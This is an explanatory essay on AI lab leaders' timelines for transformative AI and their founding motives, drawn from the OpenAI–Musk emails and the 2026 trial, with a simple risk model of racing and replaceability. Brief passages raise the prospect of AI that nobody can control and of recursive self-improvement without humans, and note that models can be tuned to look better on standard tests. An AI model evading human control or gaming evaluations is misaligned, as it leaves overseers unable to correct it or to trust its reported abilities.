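# How AI developers and investors behave when they expect transformative AI soon and believe they can speed it up

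## Who expects transformative AI soon, and what do they think they can change?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some of the people who run AI companies, finance them or build their data centres expect it within a few years, and many of them also think their own decisions affect how it arrives. These beliefs are unusual in business. A phone maker rarely thinks that its next product could remake civilisation, or that the result depends on which firm gets there first and how carefully it works. It is an open question whether the beliefs drive what these people do or whether ordinary competition would produce much the same conduct. Answering it requires first knowing who believes what.

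### The terms

A person's *timeline* is their estimate of when transformative AI will arrive. Most public timelines are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a slightly different concept that means, roughly, AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do.

AI developers define AGI differently. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, according to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026). Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google's laboratory DeepMind, requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed test is to train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity by itself, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). A system could take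 over most office work and still fail that test. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, prefers the term "powerful AI", by which he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies.

Developers disagree about how much AGI would change the world, so a date for AGI is not automatically a date for transformative AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in December 2024 that AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less", as the journalist Alex Heath reported. In his view, the world would carry on much as before, and a long period would separate AGI from superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field). Hassabis expects far more from AGI. He told an audience at Stanford's business school that it would have ten times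 the impact of the industrial revolution at ten times the speed, a century of change in a decade, as the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 reported in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable models of its time. Several labs are now working towards *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds more capable AI, which then builds still more capable AI. It is "full" when no human takes part. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that the process was starting across the industry, and OpenAI aims to build an autonomous AI researcher by early 2028, according to The Decoder. The prospect of recursive self-improvement leads people to expect transformative AI sooner, because AI would speed up its own development. It also makes a lead of a few months look more valuable, because the first lab whose models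 take over the research might widen its lead over the others.

### Three kinds of influence

People who call transformative AI "influenceable" are making a claim about themselves, which is separate from the forecast that it is "near." They may mean that their choices affect when it arrives, who builds it first, or how safely it is built, and they can believe any one of these without the others.

A company that builds data centres and rents them to any lab that pays can believe that it influences only when transformative AI arrives. Its extra capacity probably brings the date forward a little for everybody. That capacity doesn't favour any particular lab, and the company has no say in how its tenants train their models.

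*Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, the belief that if the technology is possible, someone will eventually invent it. People who think it will arrive at the same time whoever builds it can still have a reason to hurry, because they may care a great deal about who gets it first. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and now a technology investor, argued at Harvard in November 2024 that even a few months' lead could bring a very profound advantage.

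A trailing lab might claim that it can influence only safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) argues that other companies adopt safety techniques once somebody publishes them, and that job candidates and customers push rivals to match good practice. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top" and adds in a footnote that it also works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Such a company would hardly change when transformative AI arrives and would not be the first to build it, but it could still make the outcome safer.

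Amodei claims all three. He writes that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build the technology and the societies that govern it, that authoritarian states must not build it first, and that slowing down might buy "an extra year or two". He also concedes that these conflict. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Anyone who stays in front to gain influence over safety therefore gives up some time, and whether that is worth it depends on how much a single company changes the date.

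### Four combinations

A developer or investor may expect transformative AI soon, believe they can speed it up, both, or neither. Each of these four positions has a way of behaving that would make sense for someone who held it.

| | Can influence it | Cannot influence it |
|---|---|---|
| **Near** | Build it, or brake | Prepare |
| **Far** | Invest patiently | Ignore it |

A person who expects transformative AI soon but sees no way to affect it should prepare for it, for example by retraining, strengthening a hospital's computer security, or drafting new unemployment insurance. Someone who thinks it is far off but can be influenced should do slow work, such as basic research or training safety specialists, where a few months either way make little difference. Someone who thinks it is far off and beyond their influence can price AI like any other software and focus on the current quarter.

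The top left cell includes two opposite kinds of conduct. Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, takes both beliefs as seriously as Amodei does. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. Development would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as the competition allowed.

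Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about how long safety work takes. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland and his colleagues think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China would allow, so an international deal is probably necessary. These disagreements are about engineering and diplomacy, and predicting when transformative AI will arrive can't settle them. People who expect it soon and believe they can affect its pace have reason to act urgently, but those beliefs don't determine whether they should speed it up or slow it down.

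### Who holds both

Amodei is the clearest case, and his dates have been steady. He told Big Technology (2025) that he was "one of the most bullish" about AI improving very fast. In January 2025, by the Free Press Journal's account, he expected AI to outdo nearly everybody at nearly everything within two or three years. A year later, his 20,000-word essay "The Adolescence of Technology" put powerful AI as little as one to two years away, though possibly much further (Kahn, 2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he called it likely if the scaling laws (the observed pattern that more computing power yields more capable models) held for "a year or two longer". The January 2025 and January 2026 forecasts both give a window of early 2027 to early 2028, and the June 2026 forecast gives mid-2027 to mid-2028, though the match is not exact because his wording changed a little between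 them.

Altman's predicted dates have moved closer. In September 2025 he said he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no models that could do things humans cannot (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026 he told *TIME* that OpenAI would have a system he would consider AGI before the end of the year. Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, estimated that the company was about 80% of the way there, though Infobae rightly points out that there is no scale for measuring this. Given Altman's remark that AGI matters less than people think, the nearer date may partly reflect a lower standard for what counts as AGI.

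Altman is more explicit about influence. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. They also propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and say they would rather never build it than surrender human control. That promise makes sense only if refusing would change something. They ask every frontier lab to make the same promise, which suggests that they don't think OpenAI's refusal would be enough alone.

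Hassabis has shifted furthest. In December 2025 he thought AGI might be five to ten years away; in October 2026 he said two to three, as Tom's Guide recounts in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Over those ten months, the earliest date in his range moved about two years closer and the latest about six. His estimates in between are less clear because outlets report different figures for early 2026. He no longer runs DeepMind day to day. Since August he has been Alphabet's chief scientist and the laboratory's chair, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). He seems to think people can influence safety. The Free Press Journal cites a report that he warned in Dublin of a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raise their standards.

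There is less public evidence for the heads of xAI and Meta. Elon Musk responded to Amodei's September essay with "Dario is right", but he proposed no policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes. He also gave no date for transformative AI, though agreeing that the field should slow down implies that somebody can slow it. The same month, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's own delay of a model over safety and security concerns. He was claiming influence over how safely Meta builds, and he gave little indication of when he expects transformative AI.

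### Who does not

Informed people outside the labs typically expect AGI decades later than people inside them do. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts alongside "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert predicted 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

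Some of that gap comes from different definitions. The institute asked about AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, which is a much higher bar than OpenAI's "most". But Amodei's bar is high too, and he says 2027 or 2028, so definitions can't explain all of it. The panel's forecast isn't clearly more reliable, either, because the institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

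Other sceptics doubt that the current approach will lead to human-level AI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, calls large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in September 2026. That same month, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI. Neither position implies that AI is harmless or unimportant.

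Some executives have talked about AI as a product like any other. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in June 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast. In November 2023, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Both remarks are old for this field and may not reflect what either man thinks now. Amodei attributes this attitude to people looking only at what AI could do at the time, which made it seem like the latest consumer app.

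### What counts as evidence

Nearly everything above rests on public statements by people with a commercial interest in AI, who use them for several purposes at once. Hassabis has acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. Quartz remarked that Amodei's January essay "also reads as a positioning statement". Altman made two compatible statements a day apart, each suited to its audience. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that he wrote on X on 30 November that he loved "technological acceleration" but loved people more. The next day, at a conference for Amazon's cloud customers, he called the pace of progress "astonishing" and said he expected it to accelerate again in 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*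 (2026).

What AI leaders say about transformative AI may not be all salesmanship. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when their leaders called for a slower pace in September, and AI stocks fell that week, as Martin notes. Leaders who only wanted a high valuation would have chosen a different message.

The length of the delays developers commit to is a better test of their calls to slow down than the tone of those calls. In November, Amodei's "we must slow the pace" became a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining Anthropic's next model (pretraining is the first and largest stage of making one), as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the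 frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes for argument's sake that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of capability. On that assumption, the 14-day waits would add up to twelve weeks. Amodei considers the wait worthwhile as a first step, but twelve weeks is far less than an extra year or two.

Private letters and emails are better evidence of what people believe than essays, because they weren't written for the public, although a founder writing to a possible backer is also pitching. Witnesses can be punished for lying under oath, but lawyers choose the questions. Investments are harder to fake than statements, but it is easier to misread the beliefs behind them. For example, xAI raised $20 billion in a single round to speed up its infrastructure and AI development, and both investors who expect superintelligence and those who expect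 a profitable software company would buy those shares.

Promises are easy to make, so they reveal little until a rival is close and keeping them means giving up revenue or a lead. OpenAI says that pausing the training of its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost". If so, the pause is stronger evidence of what its leaders believe than anything they wrote that autumn, though that assessment of the cost comes from OpenAI itself.

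## Why did the founders of the leading labs build what they feared?

Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI in 2015, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Elon Musk, his co-founder, has said that AI is far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes both men and asks why people who talk like this build AI. In the private letters on this question that are now public, one recurring reason is that the writers thought somebody they trusted less would otherwise build it first.

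### DeepMind, Google and the quarrel with Larry Page

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Their stated aim was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Theirs was the first leading AGI lab, so they had no earlier one to distrust. Legg has said in an interview that human extinction might follow soon after human-level AI.

Google bought DeepMind, a lab that was trying to build AGI, in 2014. Musk later recalled in court that Google had all the money, computers and talent in the field (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). DeepMind's success was probably a major reason for OpenAI's founding, according to Tom's Hardware.

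Musk traces his alarm to a 2015 conversation with Larry Page, Google's co-founder. He testified that Page predicted an AI utopia and didn't seem to take the risks seriously (Roytburg 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk said he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page answered that this would be fine so long as AI survived. Musk said Page then called him a "speciesist", someone who favours humans over digital life.

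This is only Musk's side, and he told it while suing a competitor. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a version in which Page says something milder, that people will eventually merge with intelligent machines and that many kinds of intelligence will compete until the best one wins. In that version, Musk is the one who says the machines will destroy humanity. Musk says the two men stopped speaking after he recruited Ilya Sutskever, a leading Google researcher, to OpenAI.

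### "Someone other than Google"

Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because of Page's insult, but the surviving emails suggest that Altman deserves more of the credit. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects messages released through Musk's lawsuit and by OpenAI itself, begins with a note from Altman to Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he ran. A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would earn start-up-like pay if the project worked. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation".

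To conclude that he should build AI because nobody could stop it, Altman also had to believe that Google would handle it worse than he would, and that a new lab had a real chance of getting there first. He didn't argue for either belief in his email to Musk. He may not have needed to, since they had already discussed their fears of Google.

A month later Altman had a plan to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because a future with widely distributed power seemed safest. Yet when it was unclear what would be good for the world, only five people would decide what to do with the technology: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and Altman. Musk replied, "Agree on all". In November Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

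The new lab was competing with DeepMind for staff before it had published anything. On launch day, 11 December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to his whole team, and he asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought DeepMind's chance of succeeding would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He proposed paying whatever it took to hire the best people.

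In January 2016, a correspondent unnamed in the court papers warned Musk that giving AI research away, as OpenAI was promising to do, might make the world more dangerous. Sutskever largely agreed. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as the lab got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was the right strategy in the meantime, at least for recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". So within a month of the launch, two founders had privately agreed that the openness that distinguished OpenAI from Google would have to decrease as the technology became powerful.

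### The 2017 argument over control

By 2017 the founders had concluded that they couldn't match Google if they relied on donations. In July Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI needed to go from 600 graphics processors (the chips that train AI models) to 5,000 as soon as possible and would have to increase its hardware spending exponentially every year after that. He thought AGI might ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware. He wrote that with the money they had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

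China came up in the emails the same month. Musk forwarded an article about Beijing's AI ambitions and said the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, agreed "100%" and outlined a path from a non-profit to a for-profit with its own hardware in 2018, then to a government project at some unknown date. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects that "China will do it first" is not what people said when OpenAI began. The emails support this for 2015, when the feared rival was Google, but two of the founders were using the China argument privately within two years.

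Musk wanted to hold between 50% and 60% of the for-profit company's shares and to "unequivocally" have initial control. He said his control would change quickly as the board grew to perhaps sixteen people, a quarter of whom he would appoint. Brockman and Sutskever wanted an ironclad guarantee that no single person would ever have absolute control of AGI.

On 20 September 2017 the two of them sent Musk and Altman a letter headed "Honest Thoughts". They shared Musk's worry that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so they thought it a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They didn't fully trust Altman either. They couldn't see why the chief executive title mattered so much to him, and they asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also criticised themselves for letting the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive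 their decisions and keep them from pressing Musk on control.

Few documents about the founders' motives are as convincing as this letter, because the writers accuse themselves as well as their partners, and say that they badly want to keep both partners and might lose them. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit.

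In January 2018 Musk told his co-founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, supported him and warned that a lab too poor to compete might make things worse by publishing ideas that Google could copy for free. Musk wanted to attach OpenAI to Tesla, his car company. The others refused, and he left the board that year. Brockman argued for staying independent, and one line of his argument was at odds with much of the earlier correspondence: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He added that OpenAI wasn't willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". OpenAI's 2018 charter made a related promise to stop competing in certain circumstances.

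### What the 2026 trial added

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of betraying the non-profit mission, and the case reached a jury in Oakland in April 2026. He told the court that his co-founders had wanted to "get rich", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* (2026). He said a for-profit arm was acceptable so long as it didn't become "the main thing".

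His best evidence was Brockman's private journal, which Roytburg (2026) quotes in *Musk vs. Altman*. "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman wrote in September 2017, the month of the letter to Musk. He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" "our ability to choose" and "the economics". That November, after he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a non-profit, he wrote that if it became a for-profit within three months, "then it was a lie". Brockman testified that his stake is now worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

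The journal shows that Brockman was thinking about money, but not that the fear of handing Musk control was a pretence, because he raised both as objections to the same offer. OpenAI says that a non-profit seemed right in 2015 and that it later realised it would have to change its structure to attract enough capital. Sutskever's hardware estimates from July 2017 support that account. OpenAI could have needed the capital even if its president also hoped to get rich.

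Altman testified that he was "extremely uncomfortable" with Musk's demand for complete control of OpenAI. He said Musk claimed to want it only in the early days but wouldn't sign a contract saying so. When the co-founders asked what would happen to control if Musk died, Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman said he has no direct stake in OpenAI, only an indirect one through Y Combinator. Musk argued that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it. He later acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, is for-profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

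On 18 May the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk had asked the court to award $150 billion to a charitable trust and undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, according to Fortune (2026). Because he missed the deadline, jurors never weighed whether the founders had misused his donations or broken promises to enrich themselves, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains, so the verdict does not vindicate anyone's motives. Musk said he would appeal. A separate appeal, by xAI in a trade secrets case, is under way, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

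### The labs that followed

Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei had led the work on GPT-3, the model ChatGPT grew out of, so he was leaving a lab he had helped put in the lead. The founders' decision to start a second lab for the sake of safety suggests they didn't think OpenAI was handling the danger well.

Musk founded xAI in 2023 and announced it that July, with the aim of understanding the true nature of the universe. In February, Altman had texted him that his public attacks on OpenAI hurt, and Musk had apologised but added that "the fate of civilization is at stake". In June 2025 Musk gave a plainer reason for founding xAI. He said he had been dragging his feet because he didn't want to make *Terminator* real, but then realised that it was happening whether he took part or not, and decided "I'd rather be a participant." Altman's 2015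 email started from the same premise, but also claimed that his own lab would do the job better. Musk thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, and said that even if it wasn't, he would like to be alive to see it.

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 after leaving OpenAI. He testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before he and other directors removed Altman in November 2023. Former directors cited a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to board oversight. Altman returned five days after his removal. Sutskever's new company said that safe superintelligence would be its only product and that it would shield its research from short-term commercial pressure, which reads as a criticism of OpenAI.

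Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta formed a superintelligence group in 2025, is a poor example of a founder building what he feared. In a public letter that July, he promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone and contrasted this with rivals who wanted to direct the technology centrally, so he evidently distrusted the other labs' plans. But in 2016 he had called Musk's fears about AI "hysterical", according to a *New York Times* query preserved in the *OpenAI Email Archives*.

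The links between the labs are clearest around OpenAI. Altman and Musk founded it because they distrusted Google, and the founders of Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence had all worked at OpenAI or funded it. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* describes a similar pattern based only on the emails.

### How distrust becomes a reason to build

Suppose a founder is sure that somebody will build AGI. Let *r* be the chance of disaster if the rival builds it first, *s* the chance if the founder's own lab does, and *q* the chance that the new lab wins. Adding a competitor also makes everyone hurry, which raises the risk by some amount *h* whoever wins. Founding the lab then makes the world safer only if

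*q* × (*r* − *s*) > *h*

Fear of the technology alone makes both *r* (the risk if the rival wins) and *s* (the risk if the founder wins) large, but gives the founder no reason to build. The only reason to build is the gap between them, which distrust of the rival widens. In an invented example, the risk is 30% if the rival wins and 20% if the founder wins, and the founder has a one-in-four chance of winning. The new lab then cuts the total risk by 2.5 percentage points. But if the extra competition adds 3 points, the founder has raised the total risk by half a point while sincerely trying to help.

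The gap between *r* and *s* is large when a founder fears a tyrant who controls AGI, because it then matters greatly who builds it first. The gap is small when the fear is of a machine that nobody knows how to control, and hurrying is then harmful because it leaves less time to learn how to control it. Much of the OpenAI correspondence about rivals is about tyrants, which helps explain why people who were frightened of AGI ended up racing to build it.

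Every founder can apply the same reasoning and treat their own lab as the trustworthy one. Musk applied it to Hassabis. Brockman and Sutskever came close to applying it to Musk, who later applied it to Altman. They can't all have been right about who was safest, and each new lab gives the next founder another rival to distrust.

Reasoning of this kind is conditional, so a founder who means it should be able to say what would make them stop. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, a 2023 post, accepts that some circumstances could make building AGI more reasonable, such as a less careful lab or another country getting there first. It asks labs to say publicly which circumstances they are relying on, and that they would stop if those no longer held. A commenter doubted that the labs wished they didn't have to build AGI. If the commenter is right, distrust of rivals was never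 their only reason, and removing the rivals wouldn't stop them.

### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Anthropic's argument for building is more developed than the one in Altman's email. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach splits the founding thesis into two claims. The first is that powerful AI is coming whether or not safety-minded labs are at the frontier, so they have to be there. The second is that if these labs compete on safety, they will lead their rivals to raise their safety standards.

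Being at the frontier is supposed to help in three ways. Researchers can study the dangerous behaviour of the most capable models only if they have those models. Officials writing rules are more likely to listen to a company that knows the technology firsthand. A leading company can also set standards that others copy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, stresses that the phrase doesn't mean building safe AI faster than others build unsafe AI.

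Amodei gives recruitment as an example. When a candidate accepts a job because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name the practice to seem like a good fit for Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters.

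In the inequality, copying lowers *r*, the risk if a rival wins, so Anthropic could do good without coming first. If copying made the rival's AI 4 points safer in the example above, total risk would fall from 30% to 27.5%, even with the 3 points that extra competition adds.

The objection is that Anthropic is also another competitor in the race. Mowshowitz says its strategy induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practice. Anyone who, like him, considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" will think this a bad trade, because it speeds up the race in return for precautions that won't be enough. He also points to Amodei's concession that a company can raise standards from second place, which weakens the safety case for being in front.

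Amodei replies that Anthropic's record validates the strategy. He says the company has made many mistakes but has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. He also argues that if Anthropic paused, authoritarian states might build transformative AI first, that AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer do so. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how Anthropic would recognise that moment, and he thinks the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

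Nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic, so the company's record can't settle the matter. It is easier to check whether particular practices spread. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI then made the same promise, much as Amodei's theory predicts. According to Mowshowitz, neither company has delivered the full access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

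### Disease, science, money, power and fame

Amodei also has a reason to want AI that has nothing to do with rivals. He told Big Technology that his father died of a rare illness in 2006, and that within four years a breakthrough turned it from 50% fatal to 95% curable. He switched from theoretical physics to biology, studied the retina and then the proteins around tumours, and came to think that the complexity of biology was "beyond human scale". Understanding it would take hundreds or thousands of researchers, and AI might do their work. He told this story in 2025, when critics were calling him a "doomer", but he can't have invented the motive to defend Anthropic, because he turned to biology more than a decade before he co-founded the company and left biology for AI in 2014, seven years before. The motive explains why he wants powerful AI soon, but not why he needed a new lab, since OpenAI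 and Google were already building it.

Scientific ambition is harder to isolate as a motive because nearly everyone involved had it. It was DeepMind's declared purpose. In a 2017 letter about hardware, Sutskever compared fast computers to a particle accelerator big enough to reveal how the universe works, and he plainly wanted to do the research they would make possible.

The desire for wealth explains OpenAI's later history better than its founding. Members of the founding team each earned $275,000 a year plus some Y Combinator stock, while one had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's lab. Someone who cared only about money would have taken the Facebook offer. Brockman's question about reaching a billion dollars came later, in 2017, when he and his partners were designing a company with shares to divide.

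It is difficult to tell a love of power from a fear of other people's power, because both lead a founder to demand control. Musk's reported refusal to agree to give up control after the early years counts against fear as his motive, although the report comes from Altman, whom Musk was suing. Sutskever and Brockman, who knew both men well, were unsure of either man's motives in 2017, before the lawsuit.

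*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* finds some truth in the cynical theory that people at the labs expect AI to go ahead regardless and would like to be rich and famous in the meantime, but considers it overstated. The book suggests that many founders never felt the danger as real, and that in 2015 calling AI a threat to the world was a way to sound visionary and attract funding. It acknowledges that this is a guess about private thoughts. It also points to a selection effect: some people in 2015 did worry that making superintelligence safe might be as hard as launching rockets, and "None of them founded OpenAI."

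## Would transformative AI arrive just as soon without any one of them?

Altman's first email to Musk, and Musk's later explanation of why he founded xAI, both rest on the idea that somebody was going to build AGI anyway. Developers still use it to defend staying in the business. For any one developer, this *replaceability argument* runs as follows:

1. If this developer stopped, another would build much the same thing at about the same time.
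2. Its stopping would therefore change neither the date of transformative AI nor the danger by much.
3. Stopping would cost it money, and any good it can do as a developer.
4. So it should carry on.

The second step follows from the first only if "much the same thing" covers safety as well as capability. If the replacement is just as fast but less careful, the danger increases even though the arrival date doesn't change.

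The replaceability argument also conflicts with how developers talk about their own importance. A developer's importance is the difference between how things turn out with it and how they would turn out without it. If the developer is replaceable, that difference is close to zero, so a developer can't consistently claim both that its work matters greatly to the outcome and that its leaving would change nothing.

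Amodei more or less separates when powerful AI arrives from how it is built. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called the coming transition "turbulent and inevitable". In November he wrote that when many organisations are able to build powerful AI, the "how" matters enormously, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The two claims are consistent, since the first is about whether AI comes and the second is about how. But he can't then excuse Anthropic on the grounds that others would replace it. If Anthropic's way of building AI makes a difference, so would its leaving, and he has to show that its involvement makes the outcome better.

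A developer that takes full credit for AI's cures for disease while treating its dangers as unavoidable is making inconsistent assumptions about what would happen if it stopped. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that not building the technology deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Either could happen, but authoritarian powers get the technology only to the extent that others step in to build it, and in that case many of the cures would arrive anyway.

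### A three-month gap, worked through

Suppose developer A is 24 months from transformative AI and developer B is 27 months away. If A shuts down today, transformative AI arrives three months later than it would have.

If A closes, the direct delay is at most about three months. B can hire A's researchers, rent its computers and take over its customers, so it may well reach transformative AI before month 27. Every later step also comes about three months late, so the delay doesn't grow over time. If only B closes, there is no direct delay, because A was already ahead. Several exits can add up to a longer delay. If A and B both close and the next developer is two months behind B, the delay is five months.

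The argument leaves out the indirect effects of A's exit. B may hurry less because it has nobody to catch and perhaps nobody close behind. Investors may put less money into the field when fewer labs are showing them impressive results. B also loses whatever it was learning from A's papers and products. If these effects slowed B by a tenth, its 27 months of work would take 30, and A's exit would delay transformative AI by six months instead of three.

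The tenth is an invented number, but a small drag on everyone else can matter as much as the whole gap between first and second place. It matters more the further off the technology is. If A were ten years away instead of two, the same drag would add more than a year. So people who expect transformative AI very soon have some reason to think themselves more replaceable than people who expect it late, because their absence would have less time to slow anyone down.

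A's absence could also indirectly speed up B. A's staff might join B and make it faster than it would ever have been alone, and B might drop precautions it had adopted only to keep up with A.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model and held back general release of new frontier models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Customers who wanted a newer model could therefore get one from Google. But Google must have been working on those models before Anthropic announced its delay, so the episode is weak evidence of how a developer's pace changes when a competitor slows down.

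### How big the gaps are

Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called his company's six-week delay "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American labs, and their lead over Chinese models is seldom more than six months to a year. In October, he had written that Anthropic probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter piece from Tech Trenches. Amodei has an interest in describing these leads as short, because that makes the delays look like a bigger sacrifice.

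Estimates for China vary more. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind. DeepSeek, one of the best known, said in April that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. DeepSeek was assessing its own model, and tuning a model to the standard tests can make it look closer to the leaders than it is.

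DeepSeek's figure is also a rough measure of the gap between open and closed models. The company publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run them, while the leading American labs keep their best models' weights private. Many of the strongest open models now come from China, so it is hard to separate the gap between countries from the gap between open and closed models.

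All of these comparisons rely heavily on publicly available models, and labs have better ones internally. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the evaluation group METR recently examined records of three internal Anthropic models that beat anything the public had seen. If a Chinese lab matches an American model six months after its release, and the American lab had already been using that model for four months before release, the Chinese lab is ten months behind, unless it has an unreleased model of its own.

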